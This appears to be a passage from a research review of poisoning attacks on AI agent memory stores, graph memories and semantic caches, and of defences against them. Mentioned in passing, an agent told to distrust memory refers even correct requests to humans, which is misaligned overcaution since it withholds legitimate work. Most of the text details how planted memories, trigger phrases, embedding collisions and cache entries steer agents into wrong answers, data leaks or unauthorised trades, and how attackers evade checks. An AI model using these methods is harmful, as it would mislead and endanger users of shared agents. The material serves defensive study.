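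Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested whether memory stores turn tentative remarks into firm facts. The stores were mem0 and LangMem, two products in which a model extracts standalone facts from conversation, and a control that stored each message word for word. Each received a casual remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator, though Alice was really a "viewer" with much less access. In every trial, both products turned the remark into a confident statement that Alice was an administrator, while the control never did.

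An access-control agent then used the mem0 record to decide on requests, and each of the five models tested wrongly granted 72% of them. That figure depends on the mix of requests, because the agents granted whatever an administrator would be allowed to have. When given the control's verbatim message instead of the mem0 record, Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred the requests to a human, but the other four models still granted 72%.

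Kwon next removed the store and put different versions of the claim directly in the prompt. Given a plain statement that Alice was an administrator, the models wrongly granted 81% of requests. Adding a forged reference to the "system of record" did not change that rate. Adding "probably" lowered it to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model, while "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. The rate depended on how certain the claim sounded and very little on its stated source.

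A simple classifier could tell hedged from unhedged claims perfectly from their embeddings, so the embeddings did not cause the loss of uncertainty. However, adding a hedge changed the cosine similarity less than adding a negation did. A duplicate check would therefore probably treat "Alice may be an administrator" and "Alice is an administrator" as the same record, and could keep either.

None of this requires an attacker. In another test, Alice's promotion had been real, but she had since lost the role. If the correction came up in the same conversation, mem0 and LangMem both updated the record and the agent granted nothing it shouldn't have. If it came up elsewhere, the old fact remained and led to wrong grants on 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Zep, a memory service that tracks how facts change over time, did better with "probably", which it never turned into a flat fact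 in 12 attempts. However, it recorded 11 of 12 rumours and all 12 claims attributed to someone as flat facts.

Kwon tried several remedies:

- An "unverified" tag beside the mem0 record left wrong grants at 28% to 52%.
- An instruction to distrust the memory stopped wrong grants, but the agent then referred every request to a human, even when the memory was correct.
- Asking the extracting model to keep the speaker's uncertainty cut wrong grants from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that had been confident from the start.
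- Access to a reliable staff directory removed wrong grants entirely on the three models tested, without extra referrals.

The third remedy helps against accidents but is weak against an attacker, who can write a confident lie from the start. The fourth depends on the directory being correct, which the experiment guaranteed. All the scenarios were artificial and small, typically ten planted remarks with five requests each, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice.

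A larger benchmark suggests that Kwon's 100% is a worst case. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of conversations, each pair sharing one claim. In one version the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a tool or the assistant and the user never endorsed it. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from existing products, on seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the resulting memory gave some unendorsed claims more authority than their source allowed, but this happened in only 17.8% of cases on average. The rate was lower than Kwon's mainly because the models saved only 26.0% of the unendorsed claims. About two-thirds of the unendorsed claims they saved gained authority.

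Zhan and colleagues also tested labels that recorded what each memory could authorise. In a full run from conversation to action, these cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, with almost no change in success on legitimate tasks. The labels may have worked where Kwon's "unverified" tag failed because they distinguish between kinds of permission, while the tag only marks a memory as doubtful. The choice of model may also have helped, since the researchers used the one that had obeyed such labels best in earlier trials.

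Rewriting can also hide an attack from later inspection. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a summary may drop an injected instruction's suspicious wording and its source but keep the part that triggers the action.

### Conflicting facts in graph memory

Some stores keep facts as a graph. Its points are entities such as people, products or reports, and its labelled links are the relations between them. A model extracts the relations from conversation, and the software merges different names for the same entity. A "goes to" link might connect the weekly report to the finance list. If another message leads the software to add a second "goes to" link from the report to an outside address, the graph keeps both links, and a search for the weekly report can return both.

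In *ShadowMerge*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that creates such conflicts. The attacker is an ordinary user of a shared agent who can't see or edit the graph. They send one message, intended to add a relation with the same entity and type as the genuine one but a different value. Another user then asks a question that brings up that entity.

The main experiment used mem0's graph memory in three settings: medical questions, shopping recommendations and office tools. It covered 113 target entities, each with five later questions, 565 in total. The attack produced the intended wrong answer or action in 93.8% of cases, averaged over the three settings. The best of three earlier attacks, adapted to the same conditions, succeeded in 43.5% of cases, and simply stating the false claim succeeded in 28.9%. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 97.3%, compared with 98.4% without an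 attack, so ordinary use would give little sign of the attack.

Luo and colleagues also found that the false relation entered the graph and attached to the right entity in 95.8% of cases, and that the search returned it in 94.8%. Almost every retrieval therefore led to the attacker's result. The false relation ranked first in 91.6% of the searches that found it. Rewriting the attacker's message before storage left the success rate unchanged at 91.3% on a smaller sample, because it kept the entity, the relation and the false value. With Graphiti, a different graph system, the success rate fell to 80% in the office-tool setting.

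The attacker must guess which question the victim will ask and which entity it will mention. The genuine fact was also weakly established, because before the attack each graph had received 20 messages on other subjects but only one about the target entity. A company that had confirmed many times who receives its report might be harder to mislead. Doubling the number of background messages made little difference, but those messages were about other entities, so they didn't test the effect of repeated confirmation.

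Keeping both sides of a conflict is therefore not enough if the model receives them as two ordinary facts. *MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for sharing knowledge between separate agents that also records conflicts. The method compares the content and scope of two claims as well as their embeddings, and uses a language-inference model to look for contradictions. When it finds one, it links the two claims as contradictory and leaves the decision for later. It wrongly merged 1.3% of the candidate pairs in a test set with known answers. This is much better than Frias's result with a language-inference model alone, but the tests assumed honest participants, and MELD can preserve only the contradictions it detects.

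## Experiments on caches that reuse stored answers

In most stores, a model reads the matched record and may ignore it, so a match alone doesn't make an attack succeed. A semantic cache sends the stored answer straight to the user, so experiments on caches show most clearly what happens when a similarity threshold is the only safeguard.

In these experiments the attacker is an ordinary user who can ask questions but can't edit the cache. The attacker needs a question that leads the model to give a harmful answer, which the cache then saves. That question must also be similar enough to the one a victim will ask later for the cache to reuse the saved answer.

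### Poisoning in plain language

The simplest method is to repeat the target question and add words that steer the answer. In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of addition: a short request to promote something, invented background information, and an instruction to ignore the question. Without access to the embedding model, the attacks succeeded in 78% to 94% of attempts on GPTCache and 76% to 93% on the researchers' own installations of caching services from AWS, Azure and Alibaba.

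The attack worked even when victims worded a question differently from the attacker. Wu, Wang and colleagues had a model reword 20 target questions in 20 ways each, and 95.7% of the rewordings received the planted answer. When they tuned the attack to the embedding model, the share fell to 70.0%, because the tuned text fitted one wording more closely.

The attack worked less well when the cache already held honest questions very similar to the target, since these could outrank the planted one. Success also dropped sharply once the threshold passed 0.95, a level at which a cache finds few matches. Alibaba's service deletes entries after ten seconds by default, and GPTCache discards its oldest entries once it holds 1,000, so an attacker has to keep renewing the planted entry. Even occasional matches can reach many people, though, if the question is popular.

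Wu, Ying and colleagues (*Cache Me, Catch You*, 2026) reached a poisoned-hit rate of 75% on GPTCache at a threshold of 0.8 in a separate test that simulated customer service. They also describe how some applications make collisions easier by adding retrieved documents to a question before looking it up in the cache. The documents then make up most of the text, so two different questions that retrieve the same documents have similar embeddings.

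GPTCache's developers acknowledged the flaw and adopted mitigations from that paper. Alibaba told Wu, Wang and colleagues that it would add a warning to its documentation, while AWS and Azure were still investigating when the paper appeared.

### Collisions between unrelated questions

In CacheAttack, the attacker's text consists of a harmful instruction followed by words chosen to move the embedding of the whole text close to that of the victim's question. The text doesn't have to contain the question itself. The attacker can't see the cache's embedding model or similarity threshold, so chooses the words using a public embedding model as a substitute. Response times help show whether a question has matched, because stored answers arrive faster.

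Zhang, Liu and colleagues targeted 50 harmless questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They used GPTCache with τ = 0.8 and Qwen3-8B as the model behind it. One version of the attack tested its candidates on the target system and made 86.9% of the questions match a planted entry. A faster, less conspicuous version did most of its testing on the substitute and reached 83.1%. With both versions, about 93% of the matches returned an answer that followed the harmful instruction.

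Hit rates were 78% to 81% on AWS Bedrock and 87% to 88% on Azure. With only 50 questions, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Replacing Qwen3-8B with four other models left the rate between 81.0% and 84.6%, as expected, since the model is not involved in the matching.

The choice of substitute had a much larger effect. The table shows hit rates for four public embedding models.

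| Model in the cache | Attacker uses MiniLM | Attacker uses GTE | Attacker uses E5 | Attacker uses BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93.4% | 80.1% | 55.9% | 50.7% |
| GTE | 78.6% | 92.1% | 60.4% | 56.1% |
| E5 | 54.2% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 86.9% |
| BGE | 49.8% | 52.6% | 81.7% | 93.1% |

The main experiment used BGE as the substitute model to attack a cache running E5, which is the most favourable pairing of different models in the table. With MiniLM instead, the hit rate on the same cache would have been 54.2%. The main results therefore depend on a fortunate choice of substitute, but an attacker can try several, and even the worst pairing worked about half the time.

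### When the cache stores actions

Some agents cache tool calls as well as text, so a false match can make the agent take an action. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this on tasks adapted from a tool-use benchmark, with a planted entry containing a malicious command. The agent chose the right tool in 8.7% of tasks, down from 93.2%, and answered 3.2% correctly, down from 87.0%.

They also built a simulated trading agent that could place orders. The attacker asked it a question that led it to sell 5,000 shares of a stock, and GPTCache stored the response with the order included. When a victim later asked about market news, the cache matched the question to the attacker's, and the agent placed the sell order on the victim's account. Without the attack, the agent gave cautious advice and made no trades. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. If the cache had stored only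 text, the response could still have misled the victim, but it would not have triggered the sale.

### Salting, fluency filters and separate caches

Password systems add a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues similarly added the same secret string to every question before computing its embedding, so that the attacker's substitute no longer reproduced the cache's embeddings. This lowered hit rates by 9.5 to 21.0 percentage points, depending on where the string went, but most attacks still worked. A salt changes a hash unpredictably, but it probably shifts the embeddings of the attacker's text and the victim's question in similar directions, so they can stay close together.

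Another option is to refuse to store odd-looking text. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text, and strings of unrelated words tend to score high. CacheAttack counters this by choosing its words partly for fluency. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared perplexity scores but gave no detection rate. In *LaCache*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a perplexity filter reduced the attack's hit rate only from 80% to 65%.

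Wu, Wang and colleagues had more success with a check that measures how improbable a stored answer is, given the new question. Its F1 score averaged about 0.87, while the three existing kinds of filter they tested averaged 0.37 to 0.53. F1 combines the share of poisoned entries that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers warn that their check can miss poisoned answers to open-ended questions, because a recommendation of an obscure headset reads as naturally as any other. Zhang, Yao and colleagues later tested a check of this kind, and it blocked only 54.6% of plain-language attacks.

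Per-user isolation stops the cache from sharing answers between users. The software labels each entry with the user who created it and searches only the entries of the person asking. An attacker's entry can then match only the attacker's own questions, which rules out hijacking between users. The software has to compare the labels exactly, because adding a user's name to the text before computing the embedding would just be another salt.

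Isolating each person's cache leads to fewer matches. Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that one person rarely asks the same thing twice, so most of a cache's savings come from sharing answers between people. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also expect duplicate entries and more calls to the model, but neither group measured how many matches isolation would lose. The company in the running example could compromise by giving each department its own cache. A wrong answer planted by someone in marketing would then never reach finance, though someone in finance could still plant one there. As in other stores, isolation can't stop harmful text that enters through the victim's own account.

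### Comparing the beginnings of answers

A shared cache needs a better test of whether a match is valid if it is to be safe. The LaCache system of Liang and colleagues compares answers as well as questions. When a new question matches a stored one, a model writes the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of a fresh answer. The cache serves the stored answer only if its first 20 tokens are similar enough to the fresh ones. Attackers can write any question they like, but they have much less control over how the model begins its reply.

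Liang and colleagues tested versions of CacheAttack and the plain-language attacks, counting only entries that held the intended harmful answer. LaCache reduced the share of these entries that matched from 80–97% without a defence to 0–14%, and the cache still served 93% of honest matches. LaCache's check took between 50 and 108 milliseconds, depending on the set-up. When attackers optimised against it, at most 2% of their entries got through. Asking the model for the correct answer first and the harmful part afterwards worked better, succeeding in 17.0% of attempts, though the two parts often contradicted each other.

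The mathematical guarantee covers only harmful answers that differ clearly in meaning from the correct one, and a wrong answer may differ only in a date. When Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested LaCache on fluent attacks that planted wrong facts, it blocked fewer than 40% of the entries. This is compatible with the LaCache paper's own tests, because many of the attacks there planted advertisements, refusals or malicious links, which are easier to tell from a genuine answer.

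### Looking for the added text

The defence that Zhang, Yao and colleagues propose looks for the content that an attacker has added to a paraphrase of the target question. Deleting it should leave something closer to what the victim asked. They call the improvement Deletion Gain. For a stored question k and a new question q, it is:

Deletion Gain = (highest cosine between q and any shortened version of k) − cos(k, q)

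The procedure has four steps:

1. When the cache saves a question, the software cuts it into four roughly equal parts and, separately, into two-word pieces. It computes an embedding for every unbroken run of pieces except the whole question. A short question has about 15 such versions.
2. When a new question matches, the software finds the shortened version most similar to it and calculates the Deletion Gain.
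3. If the gain exceeds a cutoff, an Answer Check tests whether the deleted words influenced the stored answer. The check triggers if deleting them lowers the question's similarity to the answer by more than a second cutoff. It also triggers if a deleted word appears in the answer but not in the new question, ignoring common words such as "the".
4. If both the gain and the Answer Check trigger, the cache rejects the match and the model answers from scratch.

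In one example, a poisoned entry asks when Samuel Blackwell died and adds the year 1945, and the stored answer gives a date in that year. The table compares this entry with a harmless one that asks for the longest English word and begins with "Please tell me".

| | Poisoned entry | Harmless entry |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted text | The year | The polite opening |
| Similarity to the new question, before deletion | 0.974 | 0.939 |
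| Similarity to the new question, after deletion | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| Deletion Gain (cutoff) | 0.022 (0.003) | 0.048 (0.0002) |
| Fall in similarity to the answer (cutoff) | 0.016 (0.020) | −0.024 (0.017) |
| Deleted words found only in the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Decision | Reject | Serve |

Both entries exceed the cutoff for Deletion Gain, and the harmless one has the larger gain. The Answer Check rejects the entry with the year because "1945" appears in the answer but not in the victim's question, although deleting the year doesn't lower the similarity to the answer enough to trigger the check by itself. It accepts the harmless entry because the polite opening had no effect on the answer. On questions with such harmless additions, Deletion Gain alone wrongly rejected 47.7% to 94.3% of matches, depending on the test set. Adding the Answer Check reduced this to 5.7% to 12.9%.

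The software doesn't need to find the exact boundary of the added text. Suppose all embeddings are scaled to length 1, removing exactly the added text would raise the similarity by γ, and the embedding of one shortened version is within distance ε of the embedding of the paraphrase that would remain. The Deletion Gain is then at least γ − ε. For example, if γ is 0.03 and ε is 0.01, the gain is at least 0.02.

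Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared several defences on about 800 poisoned entries of each kind, with each defence set to reject about 5% of valid matches. Their new attack, the short rewrite, works a wrong answer into a question of ordinary length.

| Defence | Short rewrites blocked | Plain-language attacks blocked | CacheAttack blocked | Added time per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter cosine cutoff | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | None |
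| Secret salt | 37.5% | 61.4% | 100% | None |
| LaCache | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% | 108.5 ms |
| Language model as judge | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion Gain and Answer Check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.02 to 0.12 ms |

Salting did much better against CacheAttack here than in the original test, probably because the cutoffs were stricter. These cutoffs stopped most of the attack's entries even without a salt.

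Some entries that passed the check were harmless because the model had never produced the planted answer. With Deletion Gain and the Answer Check, overall attack success fell from 30.0% to 0.6% for the short rewrites, from 80.2% to 2.6% for the plain-language attacks, and from 91.6% to 1.4% for CacheAttack.

### Attackers who know the check

In a harder test, Zhang, Yao and colleagues told the attacker how the software divided questions, what the cutoffs were and how each attempt had scored. The block rate fell to 33.0%, but the attack success rate was 2.5%, compared with 26.2% without the defence. Of the 1,360 candidates that passed, 17 produced the planted answer. The attacker had mostly evaded the check by weakening the words that misled the model.

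This trade-off may not hold against a more persistent attacker. Each search had only two rounds, and the share of candidates that passed and the share that worked both rose in the second. An attacker who knew the victim's exact wording also did better, succeeding in 8.7% of cases with the defence and 58.7% without it.

The method assumes that the stored question contains everything the attacker wrote. Some systems use only the last message of a conversation as the key, so an attacker could put the misleading content in an earlier message, which the check would not cover. The method also assumes that the model answers honest rewordings correctly. If the model already gets a question wrong, an attacker can store its mistake without adding anything.

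The check takes little compute because it needs no model call when a question arrives. It needs an extra 11 to 104 kilobytes per entry, or up to about 100 megabytes for a cache of 1,000 entries. In a replay of traffic through GPTCache, it removed every poisoned answer and reduced the share of questions answered from the cache from 100% to 92.6%. On real chatbot prompts from LMArena, it rejected 30.6% of all matches but only 5.3% of the valid ones, so most of the rejected matches would have given a wrong answer.

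### From caches to memories and skills

The collision results apply to other stores that compare embeddings. An attacker planting a memory or a skill also needs text that scores well against a future request, and CacheAttack shows that this is possible without seeing the embedding model. With top-k retrieval, the planted record must also outrank enough of the other records to be retrieved.

The rates of harm measured on caches don't apply to memory and skill stores, because a model reads a memory or skill before acting on it. The model may detect a contradiction, use another record or refuse. An 87% hit rate in a cache doesn't mean 87% of planted memories would change what an agent does.

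Deletion Gain would also be hard to apply to memories or skills, though none of these papers tested this. Extra content in a cached question is suspicious because a genuine one should mean roughly the same as the new question, but a genuine skill is supposed to contain more than the request. If a user asks for the weekly report to be sent, deleting "to the finance list" from the genuine skill would probably bring it closer to the request, even though those words determine what the agent does. Both checks could therefore reject the genuine skill, and they would treat the planted twin in much the same way. LaCache's comparison with a fresh answer has a similar problem, since a useful memory often changes the model's answer.

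## Experiments on planting a memory and getting it recalled

A planted memory works only if the agent saves it, a later search returns it, and the model acts on it. Researchers often report the success rate for only one of these steps, which can be far higher than the rate for the whole attack. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted instructions through five memory systems. With one of them, Memora, the agent saved the instruction in 96.8% of runs. The system retrieved it for 44.2% of later tasks, and the agent carried it out in 12.0% of those tasks. The attack therefore succeeded on 5.3% of later tasks (0.442 × 0.120). The calculation leaves out the 96.8% because the retrieval rate already includes runs in which the agent had saved nothing.

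### Attackers who could already write to the store

Much of this research builds on two attacks from 2024, PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the model's prompt. A PoisonedRAG attacker adds a few texts to the collection that match a particular question and support a false answer. Srivastava and He (2025) report in *MemoryGraft* that PoisonedRAG's success rates approached 90%.

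AgentPoison applies the idea to agents' memories and adds a trigger, a phrase the attacker chooses in advance. Searches return the planted records only when a user's instruction contains the trigger.

Both attacks skip the step of planting a memory through the agent, because the attacker can place records directly in the store. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that most attackers lack this access and can only put questions to the agent and read its replies.

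### Writing a record through ordinary questions

In MINJA, an attack proposed by Dong and colleagues, the attacker only needs to be one of many users whose tasks all go into a shared memory. The attacker tries to make the agent confuse two things so that, for instance, it fetches patient B's prescriptions when a doctor asks about patient A.

The attacker asks ordinary questions about patient A and adds a remark giving a reason to look under patient B. The agent works the remark into its reasoning and saves the question and reasoning together. The attacker then repeats the questions, shortening the remark each time. The last saved questions look ordinary, but the reasoning stored with them still leads to patient B. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the search returns these saved entries as examples of past work, and the model copies them.

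Dong and colleagues tested six combinations of agent, data and model, covering hospital records, web shopping and general-knowledge questions. On average, the agents produced the malicious reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions and repeated it for 76.8% of later questions about the victim term. The second rate ranged from 57.0% for confusing two patients to 98.9% for swapping products in a shop, and exceeded 70% in only three of the six combinations. On general-knowledge questions with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 30% of test questions for one target term and 100% for another, with ten questions for each.

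The conditions favored the attacker. The hospital and general-knowledge agents saved every task, with no extraction step that might have dropped the remark. The stores began with at most four honest records, and the researchers mixed in 30 or 50 honest questions. The attacker sent 10 or 15 questions per target and repeated each one four or five times, shortening it each time, so planted records could outnumber honest ones.

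Adding honest records weakened one attack much more than the other two. As honest questions rose from 25 to 100, success at mixing up patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. Success fell only from 95.6% to 88.9% for swapping medicines, and from 98.9% to 97.8% in the shop. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions about patients are short and much alike, so honest records compete strongly with the planted ones. If so, the protection depends on both the number of honest records and how closely they resemble the victim's question.

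### Stores that already hold honest memories

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA on a hospital-records agent, using 50 versions of the added remark. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 52.9% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When it started with six honest records, two of them about the victim patient, the success rates fell to 6.7% and 0%.

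Several features of the test made it easier for as few as six records to work as a defence. The attacker sent only two messages before the test question. The software compared texts by edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another) instead of by embeddings. The planted questions also contained a second patient's number, which put them further from the plain test question than honest records about the victim were. All the trials used the same victim, target patient and question.

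Sunil and colleagues expect a hospital with millions of records to be safer still. That seems right for common requests, where many legitimate records closely match the question. But millions of notes on other subjects would do little to keep a planted record from being retrieved.

In the same experiment, Sunil and colleagues weakened the protection by raising the number of retrieved records from three to ten, while keeping the six honest records and using four attack messages. The attack's success rate rose from 6% to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27.3% with Llama, because the longer list had room for the planted records too.

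They also tried a filter that gave each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1. The score drew on several checks, including whether the agent's code looked safe and was relevant to the question. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates it examined, honest ones included, so the agent had no long-term memory. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of the 82 were attacks. Every accepted candidate scored exactly 1, so a stricter cutoff could not have separated the honest ones from the attacks.

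### Surviving extraction and rewriting

A memory system that extracts and rewrites what it saves can damage an attacker's text as well as an honest user's. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) tested attacks on such systems in *MemPoison*. They gave a personal, a medical and a financial assistant 2,000 honest records each and, by default, planted one record through conversation.

The table shows the range of success rates across the three assistants. The first results column is for a store that saves text unchanged, and the other three are for memory systems that extract and rewrite it.

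| Attack | Text saved unchanged | A-MEM | LangMem | mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, adapted to conversation | 43–72% | 6–31% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| MINJA | 6–45% | 11–26% | 1–3% | 3–14% |
| MemPoison | 92–99% | 89–90% | 77–83% | 91–95% |

AgentPoison failed because the extraction step dropped the trigger as noise, saved the trigger and the false claim as separate records, or reworded the trigger so that it no longer matched. MINJA lost parts of its chain of reasoning. It may also have been at a disadvantage, since Dong and colleagues planted many records for each target in their own experiments. MINJA did poorly even where the store saved text unchanged, which fits the evidence that honest records compete with planted ones.

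Wang and colleagues' attack, MemPoison, uses a trigger that looks like a name, because models usually keep names when they rewrite text. It also ties the trigger to the false claim in one statement, so extraction keeps the two together. (Gao and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of the same name is separate work on records that pass a filter and turn harmful later.) On the three systems that rewrite, the agents saved the planted record in 91–100% of attempts, and the search ranked it first for 79–98% of test questions. The model gave the attacker's answer to 77–95% of those questions.

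A high save rate does not by itself show that an attack works. In a control condition, Wang and colleagues planted the false claim without a trigger. The same systems saved it in 87–100% of attempts, about as often as in the full attack, but the search never ranked it first for a test question, and it changed no answers.

Once saved, the planted record was hard to dislodge. It still ranked first for more than 95% of trigger questions as the number of legitimate records grew from 1,000 to 7,000. After 40 rounds of ordinary conversation, during which the system merged, updated or discarded memories, the attack still succeeded 90–95% of the time. When another model paraphrased both the candidate memories and the later questions, it succeeded 77–89% of the time.

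A filter against improbable text reduced attack success further, to 40% at its strictest setting. It also removed legitimate memories, and accuracy on ordinary questions was 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting.

The trigger explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and the collapse that Sunil and colleagues saw after adding six records. Legitimate records can outrank planted ones when the question is an ordinary one about a patient, but they are unlikely to when it contains an odd name that none of them mentions.

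The trigger is also the attack's main weakness, because the success rates count only questions that contain it. The victim has to use the phrase, or the agent has to pick it up from a web page or email while working for the victim. Wang and colleagues describe both routes but don't measure how often either would happen. If one relevant request in twenty contained the trigger, a 95% success rate would mean the attack worked on less than 5% of all relevant requests.

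The choice of model mattered most when the model also decided what to save. Wang and colleagues tested this on Hermes Agent, an open-source agent with long-term memory, by presenting harmful medical advice as the user's preference. The attack always succeeded with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5. It succeeded in 71% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6, which saved the planted record in 20% of attempts.

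In another test, a separate process wrote the memories and Claude only answered questions from them, and the attack succeeded in 88% of cases. Claude therefore seems much better at declining to save a suspicious claim than at doubting one already in memory. The tests also differed in the agent and the kind of claim, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Getting ahead of other records

An attacker who can't count on a trigger needs records that the agent will retrieve for ordinary requests. Srivastava and He propose an attack called MemoryGraft, which creates such records by imitating an agent's notes on its own successes. The attacker supplies a project document, and a data-analysis agent reads it and runs the code it contains. The code builds a memory store with 100 sound procedures and 10 that are labeled with terms like "validated" but recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping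 checks on the data.

Srivastava and He then searched the store with 12 ordinary requests. The searches returned 48 records, 23 of them planted. Planted records made up 9.1% of the store but 47.9% of the results. The agent pooled the results of a keyword search and an embedding search, so a planted record had to rank well in only one of them.

The 47.9% figure measures only retrieval. Srivastava and He say that the agent then adopted the shortcuts, but they don't report how often. They also wrote the test requests, so the figure depends on how closely those requests matched the planted procedures. An attacker who can get an agent to run code from a document may have quicker ways to do damage than editing its memories.

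Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *ER-MIA*, studied attacks that worsen an agent's answers in general rather than steer it towards one action. They planted distorted versions of memories from long conversations and then asked about those conversations. With mem0, the search returned at least one planted record for 98–100% of questions, depending on the attack and the number of records retrieved.

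The effect on answers varied much more. Piehl and colleagues scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. Their eight basic attacks lowered the score by 38–73% with mem0 and by 6–27% with A-MEM. Memories with their words in random order contained no new claim but still lowered the mem0 score by 38%, probably because they took places in the results that useful memories would have filled.

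These figures come from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that scored only 23.6 out of 100 with mem0 before any attack. With the larger gpt-oss-20b, the three attacks that Piehl and colleagues tried lowered the score by 51–72% with mem0 but by no more than 5% with A-MEM. The choice of memory system therefore made more difference than the choice of model.

The attacker also has to see past conversations to write distorted copies. A second version of the attack needs only a guess at the question. One planted false answer per question lowered scores by 40–52% across three models and both memory systems, compared with 4–13% for an adapted version of PoisonedRAG.

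No single number of retrieved records is safe against all of these attacks, and the three groups found different effects from changing it. Sunil and colleagues' planted records ranked low, so retrieving more records brought them in. When Wang and colleagues planted five records using weaker attacks, success peaked at about five retrieved records and then fell, because the additional records were genuine. In Piehl and colleagues' tests, the search already returned planted records for almost every question. Retrieving 30 records instead of 10 raised the score from 23.6 to 25.6 without an attack, but lowered it from 11.3 to 10.4 when the planted memories contradicted real ones.

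The most extreme retrieval results come from the Black-Hole attack, in which Li and colleagues place vectors at the centres of clusters of stored records. They tested it on three document collections with three embedding models, adding planted vectors equal to 1% of each store. At least one planted vector reached the top ten for 46% to 94% of queries.

The attacker doesn't need a full copy of the store. On one collection, planted vectors took 77% of the top-ten places when Li and colleagues calculated the centres from all the stored vectors, and 62% when they used a tenth of them. They also tested an attacker who had none of the stored vectors but could run public search queries through the same embedding model. That attacker's vectors took more than 30% of the places in 10 of 14 collections. The attack did poorly on the other four, where queries and documents had very similar embeddings.

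The attack also lowered a question-answering system's F1 on three sets of questions that require combining facts, from 51.8 to 37.0, from 44.5 to 33.3 and from 23.2 to 7.5. However, 1% of a store with a million records is 10,000 planted vectors, which an ordinary user of an agent would struggle to add. Software that accepts only text and computes the embeddings itself would also block this form of the attack.

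Li and colleagues tested a check that runs sample searches and removes vectors that come up unusually often. On one collection, it cut the planted vectors' share of top-ten results from 77% to 7% when the attacker had the stored vectors, but only from 93% to 92% when the attacker had public queries. The sample searches used stored records, whereas the second attacker's vectors sat near users' questions.

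### Five memory systems compared

Yang and colleagues measured all three hurdles in the same runs. In each run, an agent carries out a series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. The attacker adds one piece of text to something the agent reads during the first task, such as an email. The memory system then saves whatever it normally would. Each later task starts with a fresh prompt, so the planted text can affect it only through memory.

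The table shows results for the hardest version, in which the memory already held about 48 earlier conversations. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna and worked on a mix of the four kinds of task.

| Memory system | Runs in which it saved the planted text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Share of those in which the agent obeyed it | Share of all later tasks | Runs with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
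| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 29.0% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 12.0% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

The attack failed at different points in different systems. Mem0 kept the planted text out of memory about half the time, possibly because its extraction step dropped the instruction when summarising. Graphiti always saved the text but rarely retrieved it. Its search returns facts about how things are related, and in one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts left out the instruction even though the full text was in the store. Memora can follow links from a retrieved fact back to the original episode, and so retrieve the attacker's words too.

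Letta's results varied the most. Letta keeps a core memory that is always in the prompt, and it was among the most vulnerable systems in shorter tests without earlier conversations. Yang and colleagues suggest that when there were earlier conversations, they affected what Letta moved into its core memory, so the planted text usually did not get there.

The last two columns measure the same attack, one per task and the other per run. Against Memora's agent, the attack succeeded in 5.3% of tasks. Runs averaged about 21 later tasks, and the agent obeyed the instruction at least once in 45.2% of runs. For the weekly report, one success may be enough to leak the figures.

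The attack succeeded more often in an easier test, where the memory started empty and all the tasks in a run were of one kind. Agents obeyed the planted text in 8–21% of later tasks. Yang and colleagues then had a model revise the text repeatedly, using feedback from trial runs on each memory system, which raised the range to 9–46%. For Letta, retrieval rose only from 65% to 72% of later tasks, but the share of those tasks in which the agent obeyed the retrieved text rose from 24% to 64%.

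Planted text also spread. When an agent obeyed a planted instruction, the system could save the result as a new memory that repeated the instruction. With the revised text in A-MEM, 63% of the tasks that retrieved planted material got at least some of it from memories that later sessions had written or rewritten. Deleting the original record would leave those memories in place, and an administrator would need a provenance log to find them all.

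When Yang and colleagues tried the revised texts on three other models, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, success rates were again lowest for Graphiti and consistently high for A-MEM and Memora. The differences between systems may partly reflect how much text each one retrieves, because each used its own search method and limits.

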